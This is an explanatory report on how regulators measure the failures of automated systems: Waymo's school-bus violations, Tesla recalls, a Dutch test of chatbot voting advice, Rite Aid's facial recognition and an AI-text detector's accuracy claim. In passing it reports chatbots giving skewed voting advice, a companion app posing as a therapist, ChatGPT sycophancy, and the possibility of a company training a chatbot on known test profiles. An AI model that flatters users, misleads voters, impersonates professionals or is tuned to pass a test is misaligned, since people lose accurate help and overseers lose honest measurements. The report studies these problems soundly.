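NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident on 12 January. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who helps the cars with unclear situations: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, but nobody crashed.

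In this incident, the car stopped and requested help, and a person gave the wrong answer. That does not look like the fault Waymo described in its recall. The car might have passed a test of its driving software alone.

### Which software was each car running?

The district took the five violations after 5 November as evidence that the fix didn't work. But the 19 videos were recorded between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November. Some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software.

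Report dates can also mislead. The district learned of three of the 19 violations between 18 and 20 November, after the installation was complete, although they had occurred earlier. An investigator who sorted them by report date would have blamed the new software for failures of the old one.

Bus cameras can identify a car and the time of the violation, but only Waymo knows which software was on the car. In its letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA therefore asked for the software version involved in every incident, in enough detail to distinguish one update from the next. It also asked for all relevant changes to the system since March 2020, including which cars had received each one, and any changes Waymo might make in the next 120 days. Without that last item, NHTSA might credit the November fix with an improvement that came from a later update.

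Installing a fix gradually can provide a control group. Between 5 and 17 November, cars with and without the fix were driving under the same school timetable. If the updated cars illegally passed a smaller share of the buses they met, neither the season nor a change in Waymo's total mileage would explain the difference. However, at 1.5 violations a week, Austin would have had only two or three in those 12 days, far too few to compare the two groups.

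Version records also help show how many faults there are. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it had found, so at least seven of the 19 Austin violations were not among them. The Atlanta schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, months before the August release. Waymo's fix could have fully corrected the fault it was designed for without correcting other faults that made the cars pass buses.

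### What the bus cameras added

Austin's school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. When the cameras detect what looks like a violation, they automatically send the footage to a contractor, BusPatrol, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The vehicle's owner gets a citation by post.

The cameras recorded the dangerous behaviour, so the authorities didn't have to wait until a car hit a child. Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem, because NHTSA's standing order covers only crashes and Waymo knew of no collisions related to the fault.

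Company logs also cover events without a crash. Waymo found the first known case of the fault, on 22 September, through its own monitoring. But logs reflect how the system and its operators interpreted events at the time. If a remote assistant tells a car that a bus has no active signals, a search of the logs for buses with active signals may miss the incident, but the camera on the bus still records it.

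The cameras also film human drivers. Ekbatani reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year in the district, or perhaps 3,500 in the half school year when Waymo's cars made 24, about 0.7% of the total. Waymo's cars did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that came upon a stopped bus.

Waymo said that its update had made the cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses. The cameras can't confirm that, because they record only vehicles that fail to stop. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. That count is the right measure of exposure, but an authority would have to check that it included buses the cars had failed to recognise.

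### A low crash rate and a school-bus problem

When Waymo announced the recall, it also said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. This could be true even if the cars handled school buses badly.

Suppose a robotaxi fleet is expected to injure five pedestrians over a certain distance, and illegally passes 50 stopped school buses along the way. If one in every 1,000 such passes injures a child, the expected number of children hurt is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 0.05. A complete fix would therefore reduce the expected total from 5 injuries to 4.95, a change too small to detect in crash statistics.

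Austin and Atlanta had recorded 33 passes by late January with no known collision, but 33 are too few to show that the risk is low. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a collision in as many as 9% of passes. The true risk is probably much lower, since the cars can still detect and brake for pedestrians, as Waymo pointed out.

The pedestrian injury rate and the count of school-bus violations cover different events. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA that the child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation. The crash counts towards the injury rate but not towards the violations, because no school bus was involved.

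### How many clean weeks are enough?

Suppose a city's cameras record an average of 1.2 violations a week before a fix and none in the two weeks after it. If the fix did nothing and violations occur independently at a steady rate, the expected number in two weeks is 2.4, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−2.4), or about 9%. Over three weeks, the expected number is 3.6 and the chance of seeing none is about 3%.

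More generally, the chance of a clean period is e^(−r × t), where r is the weekly rate and t is the number of weeks. The authority can also use this formula to ask about fixes that work only partly:

| What the fix really did | Violations a week | Chance of 2 clean weeks | Chance of 3 clean weeks | Clean weeks needed to bring the chance down to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | 9% | 3% | 2.5 |
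| Prevented half of violations | 0.6 | 30% | 17% | 5 |
| Prevented 90% of violations | 0.12 | 79% | 70% | 25 |

Three weeks without a violation are thus good evidence that a fix had some effect, but poor evidence that it solved the problem. To rule out a remaining rate of roughly one violation every eight weeks, the authority would have to monitor the system for about half a year, and the company would probably have updated the software again by then.

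The calculation is more complicated if the number of stopped buses the cars meet changes. Suppose the fleet in this example normally meets 400 a week, so 1.2 violations a week is three per 1,000 encounters. If schools close for one of the three weeks without violations, the cars meet 800 buses instead of 1,200. A useless fix would then have a 9% chance of producing this record, the same as for two ordinary weeks.

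Growth has the opposite effect. If the company doubles its fleet and the cars now meet 800 buses a week, a fix that halves the failure rate per encounter will leave the city with the same 1.2 violations a week. Parents would be right that the danger to children had not fallen, even though the software had improved. An authority needs both the weekly count, to measure the total danger, and the rate per encounter, to measure the effect of the fix.

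A company can also reduce exposure on purpose. Waymo later issued recalls for cars that could drive into floodwater and for cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA, while Waymo developed software fixes, it tightened the weather limits on its service to address the flooding problem and restricted freeway driving to address the construction-zone problem. These restrictions were sensible ways to protect people, but a clean record while they were in place would provide little evidence about how the software handles floods or construction zones. The same would have been true in Austin if Waymo had stopped driving during school-bus hours.

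Austin's figures show how little a short comparison can settle. The 19 videos end on 14 November, and the next reported violation was on 1 December, but that gap included Thanksgiving, when schools close. By mid-January there had been five more violations in just over eight weeks, or a little over five school weeks after allowing about three weeks for holidays. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, the district would have expected eight violations in that time. When the average is eight, there is about a 19% chance of getting five or fewer, so the fix may have done nothing.

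But if the fix had worked perfectly on the fault Waymo found, and the seven other Austin violations had different causes that continued, the district would have expected about three violations in the same period, with about an 18% chance of five or more. The data fit both explanations almost equally well. Investigators can learn more by finding out why each later violation happened, as the NTSB did for the one on 12 January.

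### The November 2026 inquiry

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. According to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, that is nearly three-quarters of the vehicles the company owns.

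Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully installed, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026). The agency wants to know what caused them and whether the fix was adequate.

If these incidents are confirmed, the fix did not end the problem. But it may still have reduced the rate of incidents, even if most came after it, because the period after the fix may be much longer. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the ten school weeks before a fix and 21 in the 30 school weeks after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by 65%. NHTSA could calculate the change from its data, but outsiders can't, because the agency has marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

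The public counts don't match. Bot Mutiny found eight Austin citations in NHTSA's summary, while Reuters gave 19 violations for Austin and six for Atlanta, fewer than the districts had reported in January. To compare incidents before and after a fix, investigators have to use the same definition of an incident for the whole period.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That period includes roughly 20 school weeks, excluding the summer holidays. At 1.5 violations a week, there would have been about 30 in Austin alone, so chance can't plausibly explain zero. If Waymo's statement is complete and the cameras have worked as before, something has improved.

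It is quite possible that the November fix in the recall was inadequate, even if Waymo's cars now stop for school buses. Waymo may have since updated its software again, or changed its routes or its instructions to remote assistants. If so, NHTSA would have to decide whether those later changes should be part of a new or expanded recall.

### Fixes that drivers can switch off

When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it opened a recall query, RQ24009, into the remedy for about 2 million Teslas. The remedy was a software update with stronger warnings to keep drivers attentive. In its closing summary, NHTSA said it was concerned about crashes of cars that already had the update and about results from its own preliminary tests of updated cars.

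This remedy is harder to evaluate than Waymo's. Waymo owns all the cars in its recall and could update every one. Tesla had told NHTSA that part of its remedy required owners to opt in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. So a record that a car received the update doesn't show that the new safeguard was on when the car crashed. If investigators count cars with the safeguard off as fixed, they may underestimate how well it works when it is on. But data from all the updated cars still shows what the recall achieved on the road, because the recall protects fewer people if many drivers turn the safeguard off.

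Tesla had also sent out updates that were not part of the recall but seemed to address related problems. To separate their effects from the recall's, investigators would need the installation date of each update, the driver's settings, and the miles driven with Autopilot on under each combination of updates and settings. They would also need to follow drivers for long enough to see whether they get used to the warnings and start to ignore them.

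### What it means to close a case

In April 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation covering nearly 2.6 million Teslas with Actually Smart Summon, a feature that lets owners move their cars over short distances with a phone app. NHTSA had reports of about 100 crashes, mostly with parked cars, garage doors or gates, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). None of the crashes had caused an injury, set off an airbag or left a car needing a tow.

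Tesla had released updates to help cars detect obstacles, notice blocked cameras, and respond to moving gates. These updates may well have helped, but the agency said it closed the case because the incidents were too rare and too minor to justify further action. The incidents could have been that rare and minor even if the updates had prevented very few crashes.

The judgment that these crashes were rare also depends on who reports them. An owner whose car scrapes a garage door at walking pace has little reason to tell a federal agency. To calculate a failure rate, NHTSA would need a fuller count of crashes and the number of Summon sessions. It can decide without a precise rate that dented garage doors are less urgent than cars driving past school buses, and an agency with limited staff has to make such choices.

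When NHTSA closes a case, it commonly states that the closure is not a finding that no safety defect exists. Cases can close for very different reasons. NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation after Tesla agreed to a recall, and closed the first Waymo investigation to replace it with an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. A company that cites a closed case as proof of safety should be able to say why the authority closed it, which software versions the authority examined, and how much those versions had been used.

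## How can a regulator test a public chatbot without the company's help?

In the Tesla and Waymo cases, NHTSA could order the companies to hand over their records. An authority without that power can test a public chatbot by asking it questions, as any customer can. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), did this before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025. It invented many voters, asked four chatbots which parties those voters should choose, and checked the answers.

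The AP also coordinates Dutch supervision of algorithms. It ran the test after news reports that people were asking chatbots for voting advice and getting slanted, random or wrong answers, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). In a survey of 1,220 Dutch citizens, one in ten said they were likely to ask a chatbot for advice on parties, candidates or election issues. Among those aged 18 to 34, the share was 17.2%. de León, Votta and colleagues extrapolate from the overall share to about 1.8 million people, but that is a tenth of the entire Dutch population, including children, so the number of voters would be smaller.

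### The Dutch test

Many Dutch voters already use online voting aids. The two best known, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, ask about 30 questions and show which parties' positions are closest to the user's answers.

The AP used statements from these two tools to build profiles of fictitious voters, each with opinions that fitted one party. It gave the profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat (made by the French company Mistral), asked which three parties suited each voter best, and checked whether the advice matched the party behind the profile.

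Press accounts differ on the number of profiles. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500 in total. The Euronews article *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) gives 200 for each party in parliament, which would make 3,000 for 15 parties. Chance is a minor problem with either number, since even 1,500 answers would give a share of 56% a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way.

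The chatbots' first choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders' far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and Labour, in over 56% of cases, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). For one chatbot, which the press release does not name, the figure was over 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share of first choices at 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA's at 25%.

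The Star's *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) compared the 56% with opinion polls, which had the two parties at 20% and 16%. This makes the chatbots look better than they were, because the profiles were not a sample of Dutch voters. If each of the 15 parties had the same number of profiles, these two parties were the right answer for only 2 in 15 profiles, or 13%. Even if the chatbots matched all of those correctly, the remaining 43 percentage points would have come from other parties' profiles. The chatbots would therefore have matched at least 49% of the other parties' profiles to the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA. For the worst chatbot, the figure would be at least 77%.

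The chatbots mostly recommended GroenLinks-PvdA to progressive profiles and the PVV to conservative ones, a pattern the AP called a vacuum-cleaner effect. They hardly ever recommended parties in the political centre. BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK almost never came first, even when a profile exactly matched their views.

Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a language model may pick a well-known party on the right side of the spectrum because it seems like a safe choice, and may fail to distinguish parties with similar views. A party's fame can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often.

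### Profiles with a known right answer

It is hard to mark a chatbot's voting advice because people disagree about what good advice is. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, use a common formula for how well a party fits a voter:

fit = −Σ w × |x − z|

For each issue, x is the voter's position, z is the party's position, and w is how much the voter cares about the issue. The formula multiplies each disagreement by its importance and adds up the results. A perfect match scores zero, and worse matches score lower.

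Suppose a voter's positions on tax, immigration and climate are 4, 8 and 5 on scales from 1 to 11. Party A's are 5, 4 and 5, and party B's are 8, 8 and 6.

| What the voter cares about | Weights (tax, immigration, climate) | Fit with A | Fit with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 1, 1, 1 | −5 | −5 |
| Mostly tax | 5, 2, 3 | −13 | −23 |
| Mostly immigration | 2, 5, 3 | −22 | −11 |

The voter's opinions are the same in every row, but the best party changes. If a chatbot recommended B to this voter without knowing the weights, a tester could not fairly mark it wrong.

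A profile copied from a party's own positions avoids the problem. It matches the party on every position, so the party gets a perfect score whatever the weights, and another party can at best tie with it. This is why the result for BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK is the most damaging one in the Dutch test. A chatbot's maker could dispute many individual recommendations, but would struggle to explain why the chatbot should almost never recommend the CDA first to a voter who agrees with the party on everything.

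With up to 200 profiles per party, many presumably differed from the party's exact positions, so the right answer for those depends more on how the voting aid calculates a match. Some of the chatbots' errors may also have been small, since a voter who agrees with a minor party on 30 statements might agree with a larger party with similar positions on 27. Asking for three parties lets a tester separate cases where the right party came second from cases where it didn't appear at all.

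### Repeating the questions

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a tester with a limited number of questions has to split them between trying new profiles and repeating old ones.

Suppose a chatbot names one of the two big parties in half of its answers. It might do this every time for half of the profiles and never for the others, or at random, half the time for every profile. A tester who uses each profile once will get about 50% either way, but using each profile several times would distinguish the two cases. The difference matters to voters because, if the choice is random, two people with identical views have a 50% chance of getting different kinds of advice.

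Testing a new voter profile is usually more useful than repeating an old one for estimating the overall share, because repeats reveal nothing about other voters. The tester does need repeats to find out whether the advice is arbitrary, which was one of the AP's concerns.

### Finding the cause from outside

The AP stressed that nobody outside the companies can establish why a chatbot recommends a particular party. Outsiders can't get the full explanation, but they can narrow it down by asking the chatbot where each party stands. If it gets the CDA's positions wrong, the fault is in its information. If it gets them right but still recommends the PVV to a voter whose views perfectly match the CDA's, the fault is in how it matches voters to parties.

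*Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation* (Chalkidis, 2024) tested how accurately language models could predict parties' positions on a voting aid's questions for the 2024 European Parliament elections. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, was 82% accurate on average, but its accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% across political groups. When the model also received information selected by experts, accuracy rose by about 9%. The models are old now, but the method still works and needs no access to a company's records.

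### Do voters ask questions like these?

According to IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for*, 47 employees of the Dutch broadcaster BNR asked four chatbots to name one party to vote for if they wanted the country to do well. Few people type 30 political opinions into a chatbot, and many would ask something closer to the BNR question.

That prompt is more realistic than a full profile, but it has no correct answer, because people disagree about what doing well means. A tester could still measure how often each party comes up, or how often the chatbot declines to choose. The AP used less realistic prompts so that it could count errors. Its prompts should have made the task easier, because they gave the chatbots far more information than a typical voter would. A chatbot that can't match a complete profile is unlikely to do better with a vague question, although it might ask for more details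 or refuse.

One compromise is to use the opinions of real people. Atkinson and Saproza used survey answers about tax, immigration and climate from 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. They gave each person's positions and priorities to Gemini 3 Flash and asked it to recommend a party. Its recommendation matched the result of the formula above in just under 70% of cases.

That sounds much better than the Dutch result, but the two are hard to compare. The German test used a newer model, seven parties instead of 15, and three issues instead of about 30. It also used real voters, so few people in the sample supported small parties. Gemini hardly ever recommended two of those parties, Die Linke and the BSW. In a test with equal numbers of profiles for each party, those failures would have lowered the score much more. To find out how many voters get bad advice, a regulator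 needs a sample that resembles the electorate. Equal numbers are better for testing whether a chatbot treats parties fairly, because they prevent good results for big parties from hiding bad results for small ones.

Neither method includes a conversation with a real voter, who might leave out an important opinion or argue with the answer. In the Oxford medical study, simulated patients did far better with chatbots than real people did, and results from simulated voters could be misleading in the same way. A regulator could check this by having a few hundred volunteers ask for advice in their own words and then fill in a voting aid.

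### Are the voting aids a fair standard?

The AP took both its profiles and its right answers from the voting aids' statements, so the aids had a built-in advantage. The test measured how closely chatbots reproduce the aids' matching, not whether StemWijzer gives better advice than ChatGPT by an independent standard.

One advantage of the voting aids is that voters, researchers and journalists can check how the aids reach a result. But their makers still influence the outcome by deciding which issues to include and how to calculate a match. Atkinson and Saproza cite research showing that a different formula can produce different recommendations. The aids also don't help a voter who mainly cares about an issue outside the 30 questions, while a chatbot could at least discuss it.

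What voters would do without the chatbot also matters. For a slim majority of the Germans, Gemini recommended a party that fitted their three opinions better than the one they had voted for. It recommended a worse fit in just over 10% of cases. The improvement was larger among people with less education or less interest in politics, who may also be less likely to use a traditional voting aid.

This result somewhat favours the chatbot, because the calculation counts it as a mistake when people choose a party for reasons such as its leaders, trust or issues outside the survey. A good average can also hide a systematic bias. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did. If millions of people followed that advice, it could change an election, even though most of them got a party that was a better match by the formula.

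Some failures are serious enough that a tester needs no reference tool. In October 2024, staff at the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), held a test conversation with a companion app that posed as a therapist. The AP's *In het kort* quotes the conversation. According to the Dutch government's reply, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Tweede Kamer, 2025), the AP found such apps unreliable, not transparent about being AI, and risky for people in a crisis. One conversation can prove that an app can pose as a therapist, but the AP would need many more to estimate how often it does so.

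### The developer interface and the consumer app

A tester can reach most chatbots through the app or website that the public uses, or through the developer interface (API). The API is much more convenient for a test with thousands of profiles, because a program can send the questions and store the answers, and the tester can fix the model version and record the exact settings.

But the API may give a different answer from the one a voter would get in the app. The app may add a system prompt, search the web, remember earlier conversations, or pass political questions through an extra filter. It may also give free users a different model from paying ones. When OpenAI tried to make ChatGPT less sycophantic in April 2025, it first changed the system prompt. A tester who used the same model through the API, without that prompt, would have missed the change.

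This matters especially for elections because companies often put their safeguards in the product. Atkinson and Saproza report that before the 2024 American election, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, even when users explicitly asked. If such an instruction exists only in the app, a test through the API will make the product look worse than it is. An API test can also make the product look better than it is, because an app that searches the web may find a misleading page about a party that the model alone would not have retrieved.

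A regulator can deal with this by running the full test through the API and repeating part of it by hand in the app, using new accounts. Suppose the two big parties come first in 56% of answers from the API and 40% from the app. With 200 profiles on each route, the margin of error on that 16-point difference is about 10 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. To have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference, the regulator would need roughly 1,500 profiles on each route.

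New accounts are also limited because they only show how the chatbot answers new users. A regular user's chatbot may draw on months of conversations showing that the user is a farmer or goes to church. To find out whether this affects the advice, testers could build up different histories on several accounts and then give each the same profile. This would take longer, and a few accounts could not represent millions of users.

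When a regulator tests a chatbot as a customer, the company gets no formal notice, so it has less opportunity to prepare a special version than under the compelled access described earlier. The company might still notice thousands of similar questions from one account, so a careful tester would spread them out.

### Publishing in time

The AP published its results on 21 October 2025, eight days before the election. de León and colleagues cite research showing that many people use voting aids only in the last few days of a campaign, so the warning could still reach voters before they asked a chatbot.

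The timing was less useful for the companies, which had about a week to examine the findings and change their products. An earlier test would have given them more time, but the parties' programmes might not have been ready, and the companies might have updated the chatbots again before the vote. A regulator could instead test some months ahead and give the results to the companies, then test again just before the election and publish what it finds.

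### A warning without an order

The AP warned voters and called on companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, but could not order them to. In March 2026 the Dutch interior minister told parliament that no Dutch body had the power to act against AI voting aids that were unreliable or not transparent, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026). The AP can enforce data-protection law, but a chatbot that recommends the wrong party to a fictitious voter has not obviously misused anyone's personal data.

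The AI Act may eventually fill part of this gap. It classes systems used to influence how people vote as high-risk, and the AP thinks systems that give voting advice should meet the accuracy and consistency requirements for that class. Those requirements have been postponed until December 2027. Even then, a company could argue that its general-purpose chatbot isn't meant to influence votes, particularly if it has told the chatbot not to give voting advice.

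The AP would also have little authority over the four chatbots it tested, because chatbots that run on their maker's own model fall under the EU's AI Office. National authorities would supervise smaller products such as keus.nl, a voting aid for the March 2026 Dutch municipal elections built on Anthropic's Claude. Its creator took it offline after press reports of errors in AI voting aids, some of which had recommended parties that weren't on the ballot. An outside test can measure how often such a tool gives bad advice, but not how many people use it. When a member of parliament asked how many people had used these voting aids, the minister did not know.

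A private lawsuit is sometimes an alternative. In autumn 2025 the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in a Dutch court over the feeds on Instagram and Facebook. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) had no jurisdiction because Meta's European base is in Ireland, but the court ordered Meta to make it easier for users to choose a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The group could cite a specific duty in the EU's Digital Services Act, whereas it is much less clear which rule a chatbot would break by giving biased voting advice.

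### What changed afterwards

The Dutch minister held talks with chatbot companies, partly because of findings by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). But by February 2026, the AP had written that the companies' measures against voting advice often didn't work. In November 2026, Atkinson and Saproza also found that the models they tried would usually recommend a party if pressed.

It isn't clear that chatbots should always refuse to give voting advice. Van der Burgt wants them to, as they do when someone asks how to build a weapon. That would prevent the errors the AP found, but it would also take away help from the less-informed voters who seemed to gain most in Germany. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, suggested to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people ask chatbots about the parties instead of asking for a recommendation. A follow-up test should count refusals separately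 from bad answers. If a chatbot refuses 90% of requests and gives bad advice in the rest, its error rate among the answers it gives is 100%, but it misleads far fewer voters than if it gave bad advice every time.

The AP seems to have run a second test before the municipal elections. *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by Beeble, a company that sells encrypted email, reports that the test covered five chatbots and that fewer than 1% of their recommendations mentioned a specific local party. A vendor's blog is weak evidence for an official finding, but the result is plausible because much less text exists about a party that is active in only one town.

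Researchers in other countries have found similar problems. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that some chatbots in Denmark never gave the Conservative People's Party, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. But they recommended the Moderates, a centrist party, disproportionately often, so the Dutch pattern of chatbots seldom recommending centrist parties does not hold everywhere. A regulator therefore can't assume that a chatbot that passes a test in one country will pass in another.

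None of these later tests used the AP's original profiles, so they can't show whether the four chatbots have improved for Dutch national elections. To find out, the AP could update the parties' positions and ask the same questions again. Keeping some of the profiles secret would help, because a company that had all of them could train its chatbot to answer those correctly without improving its advice to other voters.

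## How are errors and discrimination measured where a system is used?

The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots on made-up voters. When a system judges real people, investigators can also examine what happened to those people, if someone kept records. The FTC did this in its December 2023 case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters.

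### Rite Aid's watch list

According to the FTC's complaint (2023), Rite Aid built a watch list of at least tens of thousands of people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Cameras in its stores were set up to photograph every customer. Software compared each face with the photographs on the list and gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees got an alert on their phones. The alert showed both photographs and an instruction, but usually not the score. For most entries on the list, the instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

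Rite Aid's rules required evenly lit photographs of people facing the camera without glasses. Many photographs broke these rules. Some were stills from security cameras, and others were pictures that employees had taken of driver's licences or video screens. One employee told a vendor that most images from the store cameras were not good enough, partly because many of the crimes happened at night, when the images were worst. The company trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". An executive complained that one entry had caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day someone uploaded it.

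Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees marked thousands of alerts as false but recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of all alerts. The error rate can't be calculated reliably from their records, because the alerts with recorded outcomes may not be representative. For example, employees may have been more likely to record an outcome after an argument with a customer. They also had no training in comparing faces, so some of their judgments were probably wrong.

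The FTC checked the alerts without relying on employees by looking at when and where they occurred. A photograph that a store in the Bronx, New York, added in May 2020 had set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Another entry produced over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores across the country. More than 2,000 alerts occurred so close in time to a distant alert for the same entry that one person could hardly have caused both.

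When two alerts conflict in this way, at least one is false, although the times alone don't show which. This method can therefore establish a minimum number of errors. It misses false alerts about customers who look like a shoplifter from the same neighbourhood, which employees may find the most convincing.

The records also show what employees did with the alerts. When the instructions with an alert were only to observe a customer or offer service, employees recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another store, they called the police and asked a Black woman to leave, although they described the photograph on the list as "a white lady with blonde hair". A laboratory test of the software would not have shown how employees respond to such an obvious mistake.

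### Who was exposed to the errors

About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where another group was the largest. By these figures, a store in one of those other areas was about six times as likely to have the system ((60 ÷ 20) ÷ (40 ÷ 80) = 6). Even if the software had misidentified everyone at the same rate, people who shopped in those areas would have faced more false accusations.

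The evidence that the software itself was less accurate for some groups is weaker. The FTC found that alerts were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores in mainly Black and mainly Asian areas than in mainly White ones. Alerts with low scores were more often false. When the FTC announced the case, it said the system was more likely to generate false positives in those Black and Asian communities. That is a plausible inference from the scores, but the complaint gives no measured false-match rate for either kind of area. To measure one, investigators would have needed trained people to check a random sample of alerts from each.

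Rite Aid could have looked for such problems much earlier. It didn't ask its first vendor for test results, and that vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification. The company didn't measure false alerts during its pilot or ask its second vendor about accuracy before switching. An internal presentation on expanding the programme listed only one risk: "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance".

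The settlement bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. If it uses another automated biometric security system, it must tell people when it adds them to a database or takes action against them because of an alert, and must answer their complaints in writing. It must also set up a monitoring programme before it starts using such a system, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) made these terms binding.

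The FTC did not fine Rite Aid. An agency spokesperson told Retail Dive that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had removed one of the FTC's best tools for obtaining money. Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores, as Alder reported in *The HIPAA Journal*. Because the two sides settled, no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC's case didn't depend on an exact error rate, because it accused the company of failing to take reasonable measures to prevent harm.

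### Why most alerts can be false

A facial recognition system can be right about almost every face and still produce mostly false alerts. For example, a chain of stores might scan 1,000,000 faces, of which 100 belong to people on its watch list. Suppose the software catches all 100 and wrongly matches one in every 1,000 people who are not on the list (a false-match rate of 0.1%). It would produce about 1,000 false alerts and 100 correct ones, so 91% of the alerts would be wrong.

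The vendor could truthfully advertise this system as 99.9% accurate, because it gave the wrong answer for only 1,000 of the million faces. The employee who gets an alert needs a different number, the share of alerts that are right:

share right = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of scanned people who are on the list (the base rate), s is the share of them the software catches, and f is the false-match rate. With s at 100% and f at 0.1%, the result depends heavily on p:

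| People on the list per million scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 990 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

The first row resembles a laboratory test with equal numbers of listed and unlisted faces. Such a test can measure s and f well, but p depends only on the store's own customers. The share of alerts that were correct in the laboratory would therefore be badly misleading for the store.

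The false-match rate also depends on how a company uses the software. If the chance of a false match with any one entry is 1 in 20 million, comparing a face with 20,000 entries gives a false-match rate of about 0.1%. Comparing it with only the 1,000 nearest entries gives 0.005%, or 50 false alerts per million faces. Rite Aid probably made false alerts much more common by adding as many people as possible to its list and searching for a Bronx suspect in Los Angeles. Blurred photographs would have increased them further. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts, but the software would then miss more of the people on the list.

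### A claim of 98% accuracy

The FTC made a simpler check of an accuracy claim in its case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy for the tool, which was mainly for marketing and other everyday writing. The FTC's August 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, traces that number to a test of a different kind of text.

Students in Norway, not Workado, had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT, and published it with their test results. The 98.3% came from their test on academic text. On a mix of non-academic text written by people and by AI, their best accuracy was 74.5%. The model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts in that category.

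News of the case usually compared 98% with 53%, and the FTC called 53% the accuracy rate on general-purpose content when it announced the proposed settlement in April 2025. But the two figures aren't comparable, because the 98.3% measures accuracy on both human and AI-written text, while the 53% covers only AI-written text. The comparable figure for general-purpose content is 74.5%. The complaint also compares the detector to a coin toss, but a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of all human writing.

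If half of the students' ordinary texts were written by humans and half by AI, and both figures came from the same test, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human texts. At those rates, a magazine that used the model to check 1,000 articles, 100 of them AI-written, would catch 53 of the AI-written articles and wrongly flag about 38 human-written ones. About four in ten flagged articles would therefore be the work of human writers.

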